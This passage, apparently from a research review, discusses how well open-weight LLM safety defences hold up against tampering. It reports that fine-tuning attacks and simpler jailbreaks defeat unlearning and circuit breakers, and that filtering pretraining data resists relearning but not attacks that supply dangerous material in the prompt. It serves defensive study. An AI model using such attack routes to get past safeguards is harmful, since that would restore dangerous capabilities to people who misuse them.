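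How durable a defence appears has often depended on which attacks were used to test it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns against relying too heavily on current defences, and Hossain and colleagues report that studies differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their measures of success. *TamperTest* proposes tracking safety throughout fine-tuning, which would distinguish a model that fails at once from one that fails slowly but ends up just as unsafe. Attacks can also succeed without fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two simpler attacks raised success rates against such defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

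### A model that never learned the material

If a model never saw the dangerous material during pretraining, fine-tuning has to teach that material rather than reactivate it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed documents on the subjects WMDP-Bio covers. They filtered the documents with a list of keywords and, in one version, a second check by a small classifier. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, with no apparent harm to unrelated abilities.

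The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences the team tested. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change their scores on the biology questions, but it quickly undid circuit breakers in the unfiltered model.

These filtered models provide a comparison that most relearning experiments lack. Unlearning is supposed to produce a model like one that never saw the material, and such a model learns it slowly. Unlearned models recover it quickly, which is further evidence that they had kept it. Filtering is the only method here that clearly changes how the attack works, because the attacker has to supply knowledge as well as unlock it. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data could become the main obstacle, since collecting even the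 fairly harmless WMDP material and questions reportedly cost more than $200,000. They also point out that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms.

The evidence is limited because the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the standard biology test, so there was less knowledge to keep out than in a current model. The filtered models could also use dangerous information in the prompt, and they did well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences resisted fine-tuning and such passages together.

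Filtering pretraining data also seems to work for harmful knowledge but not for willingness to behave harmfully. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into unsafe behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests can emerge without any particular text. Their own filtered models had no instruction or refusal training, so they couldn't test whether refusal lasts longer in a model with less harmful knowledge. A chat model built on filtered data would still need to learn when to refuse, and a few harmful examples might undo that training as easily as in an unfiltered model.
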